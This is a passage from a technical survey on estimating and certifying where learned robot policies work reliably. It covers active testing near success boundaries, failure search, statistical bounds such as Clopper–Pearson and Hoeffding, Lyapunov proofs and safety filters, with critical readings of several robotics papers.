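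Suppose light and heavy pucks are equally common at first, and the policy succeeds with 90 per cent of the light ones and 60 per cent of the heavy ones. Light pucks should be 1.5 times as common among successes. If each round used only its own rollouts, without correction, this ratio would grow by a factor of 1.5 each round and reach about 438 after 15 rounds. Pooling the rollouts from all rounds, as IV-Posterior does, slows the growth, but the ratio still reaches about 3.7. An engineer who knew that the policy succeeds with 90 per cent of light pucks would calculate from this ratio that it succeeds with 24 per cent of heavy ones, less than half the true rate.

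López-Guevara and colleagues fit q with Automatic Posterior Transformation, an existing method designed to correct for samples not drawn from the prior. But their published loss contains no correction term, and their published algorithm replaces the prior after every round. The paper does not specify whether their software treated each replacement as the original prior. If it did, the correction would use the wrong prior.

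An engineer could check the estimate by running the policy 100 times in each of a few conditions and comparing the success rates with those the density implies. This would also reveal a poorly fitted flow.

### Estimating the success rate directly

The same 7,500 rollouts could train a classifier to predict success or failure from ξ. This would estimate P(success | ξ), which defines the working region, without converting a density. Testing some conditions more than others would also do less harm. For example, testing light pucks ten times as often as heavy ones would make the estimate for light pucks more precise but wouldn't raise it.

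Researchers in reinforcement learning have used a simple version of this idea since the 1990s. An *option* is a skill that a robot can call on, and its *initiation set* contains the states from which the robot may start it. López-Guevara and colleagues object that researchers usually learn these sets with classifiers that use only observable states and don't represent uncertainty. The first objection is serious, because a robot can see where a puck is but not how slippery it is. The second is weaker, because many classifiers output a probability, and the density q doesn't measure uncertainty about the success rate either.

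If simulation is fast enough, an engineer can map a policy's working region by testing it from thousands of starting states. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests policies that balance a pendulum on a moving cart from 80,979 starting states. A policy trained and tested in a simplified linear model succeeded from about 33 per cent of them. In a more detailed model of a laboratory pendulum, the same policy succeeded from 20 per cent, while a policy trained in that model succeeded from 57 per cent. All three figures depend on the range of starting states, but both policies faced the same physics in the detailed model, so the difference between 20 and 57 per cent is due to training.

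When there are only a few conditions, another option is to test every combination in a grid. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) scores a learned locomotion policy in simulation on five behaviours and 11 kinds of terrain. The policy completed 94.0 per cent of 1,650 trials on terrain, but its success rate varied widely. It succeeded at walking and dancing at least 97 per cent of the time on every kind of terrain, but at running over steps 15 centimetres high only 30 per cent of the time. If the researchers divided the trials evenly among the 55 combinations, each had 30 trials, and the policy succeeded in 9 of the 30 runs over those steps.

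The grid also covers only part of the training range. Its steepest slope is 13.5 degrees, but the policy trained on slopes of up to 30 degrees. Repeating the tests in another simulator lowered the completion rate by 4.9 points, so the map depends partly on the simulator.

### Choosing trials near the boundary

A uniform grid puts most of its trials where the result is predictable. If a policy nearly always succeeds with loads below 5 kilograms and nearly always fails above 8, the useful trials are between 5 and 8. *Level-set estimation* is the problem of finding where a function crosses a threshold, using as few evaluations as possible. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains that this problem is related to Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a function's maximum, but that the techniques don't carry over directly. Knowing a policy's single best condition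 would be little help in deciding where to use it.

The usual model for estimating the working region is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the score in any untested condition and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. It assumes that similar conditions have similar scores, so the standard deviation is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

*Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning* (2018) uses Gaussian processes to learn where robot skills such as pouring succeed, in the same simulated kitchen that López-Guevara and colleagues later adopted. It chooses each new trial with a rule called *straddle*, which looks for the highest value of

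1.96 σ(ξ) − |g(ξ)|,

where g(ξ) is the predicted score minus the threshold and σ(ξ) is the standard deviation. The value is high for conditions that are close to the threshold or very uncertain. If it is negative, the model is at least 97.5 per cent sure which side of the threshold the condition is on.

The next table applies the rule to three invented conditions, with a threshold of 0.70.

| Puck mass | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Straddle value |
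|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.95 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 6 kg | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 15 kg | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The next trial should use the 6-kilogram puck. If the only aim were to reduce uncertainty, the next trial would use the 15-kilogram puck, even though its predicted score is far below the threshold.

*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020), a later version of the work, points out that an engineer who can choose the objects for an experiment can include their properties in the search. To search over a hidden parameter such as mass, the engineer would have to prepare an object of the chosen mass for each trial.

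The basic Gaussian process is designed for a continuous score, but a trial that ends in success or failure gives only 1 or 0. To find the region where a policy succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, an engineer needs repeated trials or a version of the method built for yes-or-no outcomes. López-Guevara and colleagues also point out that Gaussian processes suit only small amounts of data. This is a drawback in a fast simulator but hardly matters on a physical robot, where 100 trials may be the most anyone can run.

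#### A map of a learned policy on a real arm

Liao, Cui and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Their policy learned by imitation, so it serves here as a comparison. They fine-tuned π₀, a published vision-language-action model, for three table-top tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (three values) and the camera's position (three values). They removed combinations that the arm couldn't reach or that made objects overlap, then ran all the rest, 2,331 trials in all. Each trial took about a minute, for a total of roughly 39 hours of robot time.

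They used the full map to measure how well 100 trials would have reproduced it. They compared random trials with *active* selection, in which they used a model to choose each trial after the first 30, which were random. The models were Gaussian processes and two kinds of neural network. The best combination overall was a group of separately trained networks with a selection rule called BALD, which looks for conditions where each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

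Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. This reduction is useful but modest, and random testing was a strong baseline. Part of the reduction may come from the type of model rather than the choice of trials, because the random baseline always used a Gaussian process while the best active method used neural networks.

The full map shows why the training range is a poor substitute for the working region. The policy performed much worse at a table height of 1 inch than at 3 inches, even though it had equally many demonstrations at both. Object position affected performance most, followed by camera position and then table height, but this order depends on how far the researchers moved each one. The new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the familiar positions, while the new table height was only 1 inch from the familiar heights.

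Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about success rates. First, Liao and colleagues ran each combination only once, because the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a trial. But every method still had some prediction error, which they suggest may be partly due to randomness in the policy or inconsistent scoring. Second, their scores give partial credit. In the block task, touching the block earns 1.5 points and lifting it earns 2. An average of 1.5 could come from a policy that always touches the block but never lifts it, or from one that lifts it three times in four and otherwise scores zero. Only the second case would belong in a working region for lifting.

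*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) avoids the second problem when outcomes are binary, because its model then predicts the probability of success. The method shares information between similar tasks and similar policies, and chooses the experiment that should be most informative. Each experiment pairs a task with a policy, whereas Liao and colleagues vary the physical conditions for a single policy.

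#### ROBOGATE's two stages

*ROBOGATE* uses boundary-focused sampling on a much larger scale. It is a preprint by a single author at AgentAI, a company in Seoul. Its boundary map describes a scripted pick-and-place controller in simulation, so the map is evidence about the sampling method but not about any learned policy.

The first stage ran 20,000 trials spread evenly over the parameter ranges. Half used a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, and half used another arm with a suction gripper and fewer parameters. For the Franka, the author then divided each parameter's range into ten bins and looked for bins with a success rate between 30 and 70 per cent. The second stage ran another 10,000 Franka trials inside the ranges those bins covered. The author assigned 30 per cent of these to the region where friction was below 0.3 and mass was at least 0.5 kilograms, because the success rate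 changed fastest there.

Only 31.1 per cent of the second-stage trials fell in the zone where the success rate is between 30 and 70 per cent. One likely reason is that the method uses a separate range for each parameter, and together these ranges define a box. The friction needed for a good grip rises with the mass, so the boundary is a curve, and much of the box is far from it.

*ROBOGATE* then fits a logistic regression to all 20,000 Franka trials. Its AUC is 0.780, meaning that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success 78 per cent of the time. The first-stage model's AUC was 0.754. *ROBOGATE* attributes the improvement to better-placed trials, but the second model was also fitted to twice as much Franka data, and if each AUC was calculated on that model's own trials, the two aren't directly comparable.

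A simpler regression on friction and mass gives the friction needed for a 50 per cent success rate with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

This gives about 0.56 at 0.5 kilograms and 0.82 at 1 kilogram. The preprint's text gives 0.62 for 1 kilogram, which doesn't match its formula. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the formula requires more friction than the highest value tested, 1.2.

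The formula is more useful than a separate limit for each parameter. The preprint also estimates the mass at which success falls to 50 per cent when everything else varies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.75 kilograms. The interval is wide partly because that mass depends on friction. In Liao and colleagues' data, by contrast, the effects of camera position and table height were additive. An engineer can't assume either pattern without testing combinations of parameters.

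A 50 per cent boundary is also too lenient for most uses. *ROBOGATE* requires a grasp success rate of 92 per cent for deployment, yet it recommends an operating limit of friction above 0.49, where success averages 50 per cent. Changing the target from 50 to 92 per cent in the same regression raises the friction required at 0.5 kilograms from 0.56 to 1.38, which is beyond the tested range. By this model, the controller could reach 92 per cent only with objects lighter than about 0.25 kilograms. These figures average over obstacles, joint errors and the other parameters, so the controller might do better in a tidy workspace.

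Boundary sampling also requires a policy that succeeds under some conditions. The preprint tested seven vision-language-action models, most of which learned by imitation, on 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every time. One had succeeded 97.65 per cent of the time in a different simulator. Since the models failed even with ordinary objects and lighting, changing friction or mass would have revealed nothing until someone found the cause of the failures.

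### Searching for failures

Some methods search for failures without mapping where failure begins. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. A second reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each step before the end, it receives a reward of log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty based on how far the system was from failing.

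Suppose a walking robot falls after either one violent shove, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or three moderate shoves in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The three shoves together have a probability of 1 in 125, which gives a log probability of −4.8, compared with −6.9 for the single shove. The agent should therefore learn to use the three shoves. Without the log-probability term, the search might return a failure so unlikely that no engineer would need to plan for it.

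Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for events in which only the new one fails. This version would suit a fine-tuned policy, such as the one for Julian and colleagues' grasping arm, because it searches for failures that the fine-tuning introduced.

A search for the most likely failure finds a failure but doesn't map the region where the policy works. Even the probability of that failure is a poor guide to the total risk. A failure path with a probability of 1 in 1,000 might be the only one, or there might be 500 others, each half as likely, bringing the total failure rate to about 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that search methods generally can't prove that no failure exists.

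Other methods search over conditions that are fixed before the rollout starts. *RoboMD* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to find changes to a scene that make manipulation policies fail. Most of the policies it tested learned by imitation, but one learned by reinforcement learning on stored data. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) searches for failures of three simulated reinforcement-learning agents, a walking humanoid, a self-driving car and a parking car. A small network, trained on logs from the agent's own training, predicts the chance of failure. The search favours conditions that are likely to cause failure and different from those already found. Compared with an earlier tool that looked only for likely failures, it found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures for the self-driving car and up to 40 per cent more for the parking car.

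A map of the working region based on training logs would partly describe earlier versions of the policy, because the logs record what the agent did while it was still learning. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 4,547 logged parking configurations with the finished agent. It passed 71 that had originally failed, about 60 per cent of the logged failures, and failed 20 that had originally passed. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

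Like the earlier tools, *DreamTest* learns from the log, but it uses every step of each episode instead of only the outcome. Its model learns how the environment responds and how the agent tends to act, then generates complete episodes for a new configuration. It scores each generated episode by multiplying the probability of ending at each step by the predicted probability that ending there is a failure, then adding the products. For example, if an episode has a 20 per cent chance of ending at a step with a predicted failure probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise ends at a step where that probability is 10 per cent, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

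Xu and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the scores ranked failures above successes. Their method beat the best alternative by 97 per cent for parking, 12 per cent for a humanoid and 39 per cent for a self-driving car. It also led on five sets of configurations outside the training distribution, such as unfamiliar parking spaces and more winding roads. These gains are relative. A random ranking gives an area about equal to the failure rate, which is only 0.014 for parking, so a method could nearly double a low value and still miss many failures.

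An engineer can't estimate a policy's success rate by counting successes in a targeted search. *ROBOGATE*'s two stages of Franka trials had success rates of 33.3 and 63.9 per cent, which combine to 48.6 per cent. The combined figure depends on how many trials each stage included, so a different split would have changed it even with the same controller. To promise a user a success rate, a developer needs trials drawn from the conditions the user will meet, and a bound on how far the observed rate could be from the true one.

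## Statistical and formal guarantees over a range of conditions

A policy can pass five physical trials in a row and still fail quite often in use. A guarantee needs to state both the highest failure rate consistent with the trials and how often such claims are wrong.

### From trials to an upper bound

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each rollout under fixed conditions, and the rollouts don't influence one another. The probability of k or fewer failures in N rollouts is then

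P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j rollouts fail. This probability shrinks as p grows, because an unreliable policy seldom produces a good set of results. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* is the value of p at which the probability has shrunk to a chosen small number δ. GS and colleagues use δ = 0.1, which gives 90 per cent confidence. An engineer who always tests this way will report a bound below the true failure rate in at most one test in ten.

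If no rollout fails, the sum has only one term, and the bound p_max satisfies

(1 − p_max)ᴺ = δ, so p_max = 1 − δ^(1/N).

To certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, the engineer needs 45 rollouts without a failure, because N must be at least ln 0.1 / ln 0.95, or 44.9. Five successes out of five give an upper bound of 37 per cent on the failure rate. Lei and colleagues' 1,000 successes out of 1,000 give 0.23 per cent, but that bound applies to their mixture of tasks, not to each task separately. The usual margin of error based on the normal curve is useless here because it is zero when there are no failures, even after a single rollout. IV-Posterior's "policy certificate" is not a guarantee in this sense, because it is a fitted density without a bound on its error.

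Each failure raises the number of rollouts needed for the same 5 per cent claim, as GS and colleagues calculate:

| Failures observed | Rollouts needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A good policy can fail a short test. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time is well within the limit, but it has only a 64 per cent chance of completing 45 rollouts without a failure.

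The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the engineer fixes N in advance, so it does not cover starting with 45 rollouts and adding more if one fails. GS and colleagues recommend a similar approach, adding rollouts only while certification still looks feasible. A single test has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a policy that fails 5 per cent of the time. If the engineer checks after 45, 77 and 105 rollouts and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to nearly 18 per cent. Sequential testing methods correct for these repeated checks.

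#### Several conditions at once

Testing several conditions creates the same kind of problem. If an engineer calculates a 90 per cent bound at each of nine grid points, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 61 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of points. With δ = 0.1/9, certifying each point takes 88 rollouts without a failure, or 792 in total, and all nine bounds then hold simultaneously with 90 per cent confidence.

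The number of rollouts needed at each point grows slowly as the grid gets larger. A full grid of eight parameters with five values each has 390,625 points and would need only 296 rollouts at each point, but about 116 million in total.

Requiring every rollout to succeed also becomes unrealistic. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time in every condition has about a one in 3,000 chance of completing all 792 rollouts without a failure. To certify a grid, the engineer should plan for some failures and run more rollouts.

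### CORE-RL's test of twelve policies

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a buyer who can't look inside a supplier's policy and can only send it observations and receive actions. They tested the method on three simulated tasks, which involved a walking robot (SafetyAnt), a car that drives to a goal (SafetyCar) and a simpler robot that does the same (SafetyPointGoal). For each task they trained one policy with each of four algorithms. These were PPO, TRPO and a "Lagrangian" version of each, which adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the average safety cost near a limit. They ran each policy for 10,000 rollouts in every setting.

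A rollout counts as a failure if the policy doesn't achieve the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget, here 100. Both conditions are needed because a policy can avoid unsafe behaviour by stopping early, without completing the task. On SafetyAnt, sensor noise at a setting of 0.05 reduced the PPO policy's safety violations from 97.5 per cent of rollouts to none, but its task failures rose from 15.6 to 85.7 per cent.

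Without noise, ten of the twelve policies did not meet the 5 per cent limit. The two that met it were both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, one on SafetyAnt (0.81 per cent of rollouts failed, with a bound of 1.04 per cent) and the other on SafetyPointGoal (2.87 per cent failed, with a bound of 3.28 per cent).

#### A near miss

On SafetyCar, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 460 of 10,000 rollouts (4.60 per cent). This observed rate was under the limit, but CORE-RL rejected the policy because the upper bound on its failure rate, 5.10 per cent, was above the limit.

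The policy is rejected only because of the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the same 460 failures would give a bound of about 4.9 per cent, and the policy would pass. The correction is right for a buyer who wants the bounds at all nine grid points to hold simultaneously, but unnecessarily strict for one who cares only about noise-free operation.

Rejection also doesn't show that the policy is bad. GS and colleagues ran the car under normal conditions in two other sets of 10,000 rollouts, as baselines for other tests, and counted 481 and 459 failures. The three sets together contain 1,400 failures in 30,000 rollouts. The corrected bound for that total is about 4.95 per cent, which would pass. An engineer who had planned 30,000 rollouts from the start could therefore have certified the policy, but pooling the results only after seeing a rejection would be the same peeking as before.

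#### Noise, mass, friction and delay

The next table shows how often the PPO and TRPO-Lagrangian policies failed on SafetyCar, counting both task failures and excess safety cost.

| Condition | PPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.52% | 4.60% |
| Action noise, 0.05 | 19.60% | 4.44% |
| Sensor noise, 0.05 | 74.50% | 74.06% |
| Mass and friction both 25% lower | 19.33% | 5.25% |
| Mass and friction both 25% higher | 21.64% | 4.67% |
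| Actions delayed by 5 steps | 12.38% | 4.20% |
| "Mild" change of layout | 90.94% | 18.91% |
| "Hard" change of layout | 68.26% | 15.80% |

The sensor noise does by far the most damage to the safer policy. The same noise raised PPO's task failures from 0 to 70 per cent, and training with a safety penalty gave no protection against it.

Mass and friction had little effect on the failure rate within these ranges. TRPO-Lagrangian failed between 4.59 and 5.25 per cent of the time across all nine combinations, and CORE-RL rejected all nine, including the one with normal mass and friction. The policy was close to the limit to begin with, so the nine rejections are not evidence that it was sensitive to mass or friction.

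The study describes the policy as unreliable under delay, but in its results the policy passed at seven of the nine delayed settings and at none of the three without delay. Its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 with a five-step delay, so the car may have made less progress and met fewer hazards. Both policies also did worse on the "mild" layouts than on the "hard" ones, which is a good reason not to rely on such labels.

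Near the limit, whether a policy passes depends partly on chance. The policy passed with action noise of 0.05 (a bound of 4.93 per cent) and failed without it. The observed rates were 4.44 per cent with noise and 4.60 per cent without, a difference of about half a standard error, so the result doesn't show that noise helps.

#### What the certificate leaves out

The results of GS and colleagues cover only one trained copy for each algorithm and task, so they don't support firm conclusions about the algorithms. The results can still certify a particular policy, because the buyer will use that exact copy.

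The certificate also applies only at the grid points. The car's failure rate rises from under 5 per cent at sensor noise of 0 to 74 per cent at 0.05, but the test doesn't show where in that range the rise occurs. Treating the area between two certified points as certified assumes that the policy doesn't fail there, which is often plausible but isn't part of the guarantee.

The failure rate depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. At a setting of 0.05, the TRPO-Lagrangian car failed 74 per cent of the time with Gaussian sensor noise and 56 per cent with uniform noise. Under a bounded attack of 0.06, it failed 4.7 per cent of the time. Deliberate interference should be worse than random noise of similar size, so either the attack was weak or the two scales aren't comparable. Either way, a buyer can't infer from the attack result that the car will tolerate ordinary sensor noise. None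 of the three tests represents a misaligned camera, which would shift every image in the same way.

The choice of safety budget can also reverse the result. The tests used a budget of 100, four times the training limit on average cost. On SafetyPointGoal, the average bound for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy across the nine attack settings was 3.3 per cent with a budget of 100, 19.9 per cent with 50, and 47.5 per cent with 25, which was the training limit.

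### Bounding the average reward

Clopper–Pearson needs outcomes that are either success or failure. For a quantity such as reward, GS and colleagues use *Hoeffding's inequality*. If the total reward of a rollout always lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average is at least

observed average − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

With 10,000 rollouts and nine grid points, the square root is 0.015, so the formula subtracts 1.5 per cent of the width of the range. On SafetyPointGoal with action noise of 0.05, the PPO policy earned 26.45 on average, and the lower bound was −273.54. This difference of about 300 implies that the assumed range was about 20,000 wide.

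Such a bound is uninformative because a policy that did nothing useful could satisfy it. To reduce the amount subtracted from 300 to 10 with the same reward range, the engineer would need about 9 million rollouts. If the reward could vary by only 100, the existing 10,000 rollouts would reduce it to 1.5. On SafetyAnt, where the TRPO-Lagrangian policy earned 2,863, subtracting the same 300 leaves a usable bound of 2,563.

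The inequality is general, but its bounds are looser because it uses only the end points of the range and ignores how closely the rewards cluster. It also works for failure rates, with a range of 0 to 1, but for the 460 failures on SafetyCar it would give a bound of 6.10 per cent, compared with 5.10 per cent from Clopper–Pearson.

Some rollouts can also be dangerous even when the average is within the safety budget. The same car had an average safety cost of 28.88, with an upper bound of 43.88, less than half the budget, but 3 per cent of its rollouts exceeded the budget.

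### Enlarging a verified region during training

CORE-RL tests a finished policy but does not help a developer whose policy fails. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) makes testing part of training. Its method produces a policy and a region of starting states in which the policy has passed a statistical test.

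The region is an ellipsoid, written as the set of states s for which sᵀPs ≤ 1. The matrix P determines how long each axis is and where it points. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a small ellipsoid that a simplified model of the robot shows to be safe.
2. Train the policy on a selection of starting states and disturbances, rewarding good performance and penalising any violation of the safety limits.
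3. Test it on new starting states drawn evenly from the ellipsoid. If it breaks a limit or earns much less than it did in its worst training case, add that case to the training set and return to step 2.
4. When it passes without a failure, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat.
5. If no policy passes on the longer axis, restore the last successful policy and fix that axis. Stop when every axis is fixed.

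A pass means, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of the starting states lead to violations. Under the failure-free formula, this guarantee requires 459 successes in a row.

Repeated testing raises the Bonferroni problem again. Each test has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing a policy that violates the limits too often. If a developer tested 50 such policies, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 39 per cent. Curcio and colleagues restart the test after every change to the policy but describe no correction for the number of attempts. One fresh test of the finished policy, with its pass mark set in advance, would solve this.

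#### Results in simulation

Curcio and colleagues used a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables, and a quadcopter, which has twelve. The verified region grew to 6.14 times its original size for the cart and pole, and to 224 times for the quadcopter. If both figures are ratios of volume, the average axis became 57 per cent longer in each case, and the quadcopter's figure is larger because the same lengthening increases volume more in twelve dimensions than in four.

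They also trained four kinds of policy with SAC and domain randomisation, and none passed the test. In the enlarged regions, plain SAC broke a safety limit from 20.2 per cent of starting states on the cart and 18.7 per cent on the quadcopter. A version with a penalty for violations did better on the cart (7.1 per cent) but much worse on the quadcopter (54.1 per cent). The learning curves of all four had levelled off, so no one could have spotted the problem from the training score.

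These figures don't rule out SAC producing a verifiable policy, because the two methods were trained under different conditions. The new method uses an *evolution strategy*, which makes random changes to the network's parameters, runs complete rollouts and moves towards the changes that scored best. Training took about 2.5 hours on the cart and 14 hours on the quadcopter with 1,000 processor cores, whereas SAC took about 4 and 10 hours on one core. Only the new method could retrain on the cases where its policy had failed, and SAC might have closed some of the gap with the same opportunity.

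#### Results on hardware

On a physical cart, Curcio and colleagues compared two versions of their policy, one trained with added noise and one without, and a conventional linear controller. They released the cart 10, 20 and 28 centimetres from its target. The policy trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The one trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds, and the linear controller took 19 to 20. With a powerful fan blowing at the cart, the policy trained with noise still settled in under 2 seconds.

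The quadcopter flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. The policy trained with noise again followed the path most closely, with and without the fan. The linear controller failed when the fan was on. The researchers don't give the number of trials for either machine, so the results show that the policies can work on hardware but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

The researchers ran none of the SAC policies on hardware, so it remains unclear whether failing the simulated test predicts failure on a real machine. The nearest evidence comes from policies saved after the first stage of training, when the ellipsoid was still small. The cart policy trained without noise couldn't stabilise the pole when deployed, and neither early quadcopter policy completed the course in a more detailed simulator. These policies had all passed the statistical test, which is required to leave the first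 stage, so a certificate from one simulator didn't carry over even to a more detailed one.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and that its size can measure readiness. That is plausible, but the later policies had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the region's size from the effect of the extra training.

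### Proof with a Lyapunov function

The small ellipsoid at the start of this method comes from a mathematical proof, without trials. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), describes the main tool, *Lyapunov's direct method*. An engineer looks for a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step under the policy reduces V, the state must approach the target. The set of starting states from which the robot reaches the target is called the *region of attraction*.

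An invented example with one dimension shows how this works. Let x be a robot's tilt away from upright, in suitable units, and let the tilt change according to

x_next = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u.

Without control, any tilt grows. The policy u = −x turns this into

x_next = 0.5x + 0.5x³.

Let V(x) = x². One step multiplies x by 0.5 + 0.5x², which is less than 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so V decreases everywhere in that interval except at 0. A robot that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and on towards zero. One that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.22, then 1.51, and falls over. The region of attraction is exactly the interval between −1 and 1.

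The proof covers every starting state in the interval, which no finite number of rollouts could do. It can also cover a range of physical conditions. Replacing the second 0.5 with an environment parameter ξ gives x_next = 0.5x + ξx³, and V now falls whenever x² is less than 0.5/ξ. At ξ = 1 the region of attraction shrinks to tilts below 0.71, and it is larger for any smaller positive ξ. This single calculation therefore shows that tilts below 0.71 are safe for every ξ from 0 to 1, including values that a grid of tests would skip.

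With disturbances, a weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Suppose wind can add up to 0.1 to the tilt in either direction at each step, with ξ back at 0.5. A robot that starts within 0.87 of upright stays within 0.87 and settles to within about 0.21, though it may never stand exactly upright. Control engineers call this property *input-to-state stability*. The effect of the starting state dies away, and the remaining deviation depends on the size of the disturbance.

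#### The equations must describe the robot

Engineers don't have an exact equation for the dynamics of a real robot. Curcio and colleagues split the dynamics into a known linear part and an unknown remainder, and proved their starting region safe with the remainder left out. The proof also covers only a linear controller, not the neural policy they trained afterwards. This certified linear controller failed on the quadcopter when the fan was on. The mathematics was correct, but the real machine didn't satisfy its assumptions.

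A neural policy makes the proof harder in another way. In the example, one line of algebra shows that V falls, but with a neural policy the engineer has to show this at every state in the region for a function with thousands of parameters. Curcio and colleagues note that whether existing tools can do this depends on the type of network, the model of the robot and the complexity of the region.

### Reachability and safety filters

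Stability and safety are different properties. A robot 0.5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second is still within its limits, but if its maximum deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop. *Reachability analysis* finds such states by working backwards from collisions. The remaining states are those from which some sequence of actions can keep the robot within its limits forever.

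The result depends on the environment parameters. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the wheels can slow this robot by about 2 metres per second each second. If the true coefficient is 0.1, stopping takes 2 metres, and a set calculated for 0.2 will include states that lead to a crash.

Schoellig and colleagues explain that the standard calculation uses a grid over the state space, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 10⁸ points for the cart and 10²⁴ for the quadcopter. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 54 variables for its joint angles and speeds alone. The largest system the statistical method has handled so far is the quadcopter, with twelve variables, and Curcio and colleagues leave humanoids and four-legged robots to future work.

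Reachability also shows only that safe actions exist, not that the policy will choose them. A *safety filter* addresses this by checking each action before the robot carries it out. If the action would take the robot out of the safe set, the filter changes it as little as possible. One kind of filter avoids calculating the whole set by accepting an action only if it can plan a backup route from the next state to a small region already known to be safe.

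A filter works with any policy, including a network that nobody can analyse. This makes it attractive for model-free reinforcement learning, for which Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". However, the filter needs a model of the robot, which model-free training avoids. The filter's changes to the policy's actions also protect the robot without ensuring that it completes its task. For example, an arm that stops short of every obstacle may never finish packing a box.

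### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson on a grid | a maximum failure rate at each tested condition | independent rollouts; tests that match real use |
| Hoeffding on a grid | a minimum average reward at each tested condition | the same, and known limits on the reward |
| Random tests within a region | a maximum failure rate averaged over the region | the same, and starting states as common in use as in the test |
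| Lyapunov function | convergence from every state in a region | equations, or bounds on their error, that hold for the real robot |
| Reachability with a filter | no violation from any state in the safe set | the same, and few enough state variables to compute a safe set or backup route |

The guarantee in the third row is easy to overestimate. A violation rate of 1 per cent over a region could mean that every starting state has a small risk, or that 1 per cent of them always lead to a violation. In the second case, the failure rate in use depends on where the robot usually starts. If a warehouse uses only one-twentieth of the region, and that part contains all the bad states, its robots will fail 20 per cent of the time without contradicting the certificate. The engineer can guard against this by drawing the test conditions from records of actual use, or by certifying smaller regions separately.

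A proof covers every condition in its range rather than an average over them, but it guarantees nothing if its model is wrong. A statistical test needs no equations and can include any condition that the simulator or laboratory can reproduce. For most learned policies on robots with many joints, it is the only practical choice. The strongest version would use trials on the physical robot, where 45 successes in a row support a claim that no simulated test can support. That claim would still cover only the conditions of those trials, regardless of which operating conditions the developer has legally declared.

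Certified policies still need monitoring in use. A robot certified to fail on no more than 1 per cent of tasks can still fail about ten times a day if it performs 1,000 tasks daily. Motors also wear and cameras shift, which can take the robot outside its certified conditions without anyone noticing. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia develops two monitors, one that detects inconsistency between successive plans and one that detects when a task isn't progressing as it should. Neither needs examples of past failures. Agia tested them on policies trained by imitation, so it is still unclear how well they work for reinforcement learning. A monitor can also miss failures or raise the alarm too late, and the robot needs a safe way to stop when the alarm is raised.
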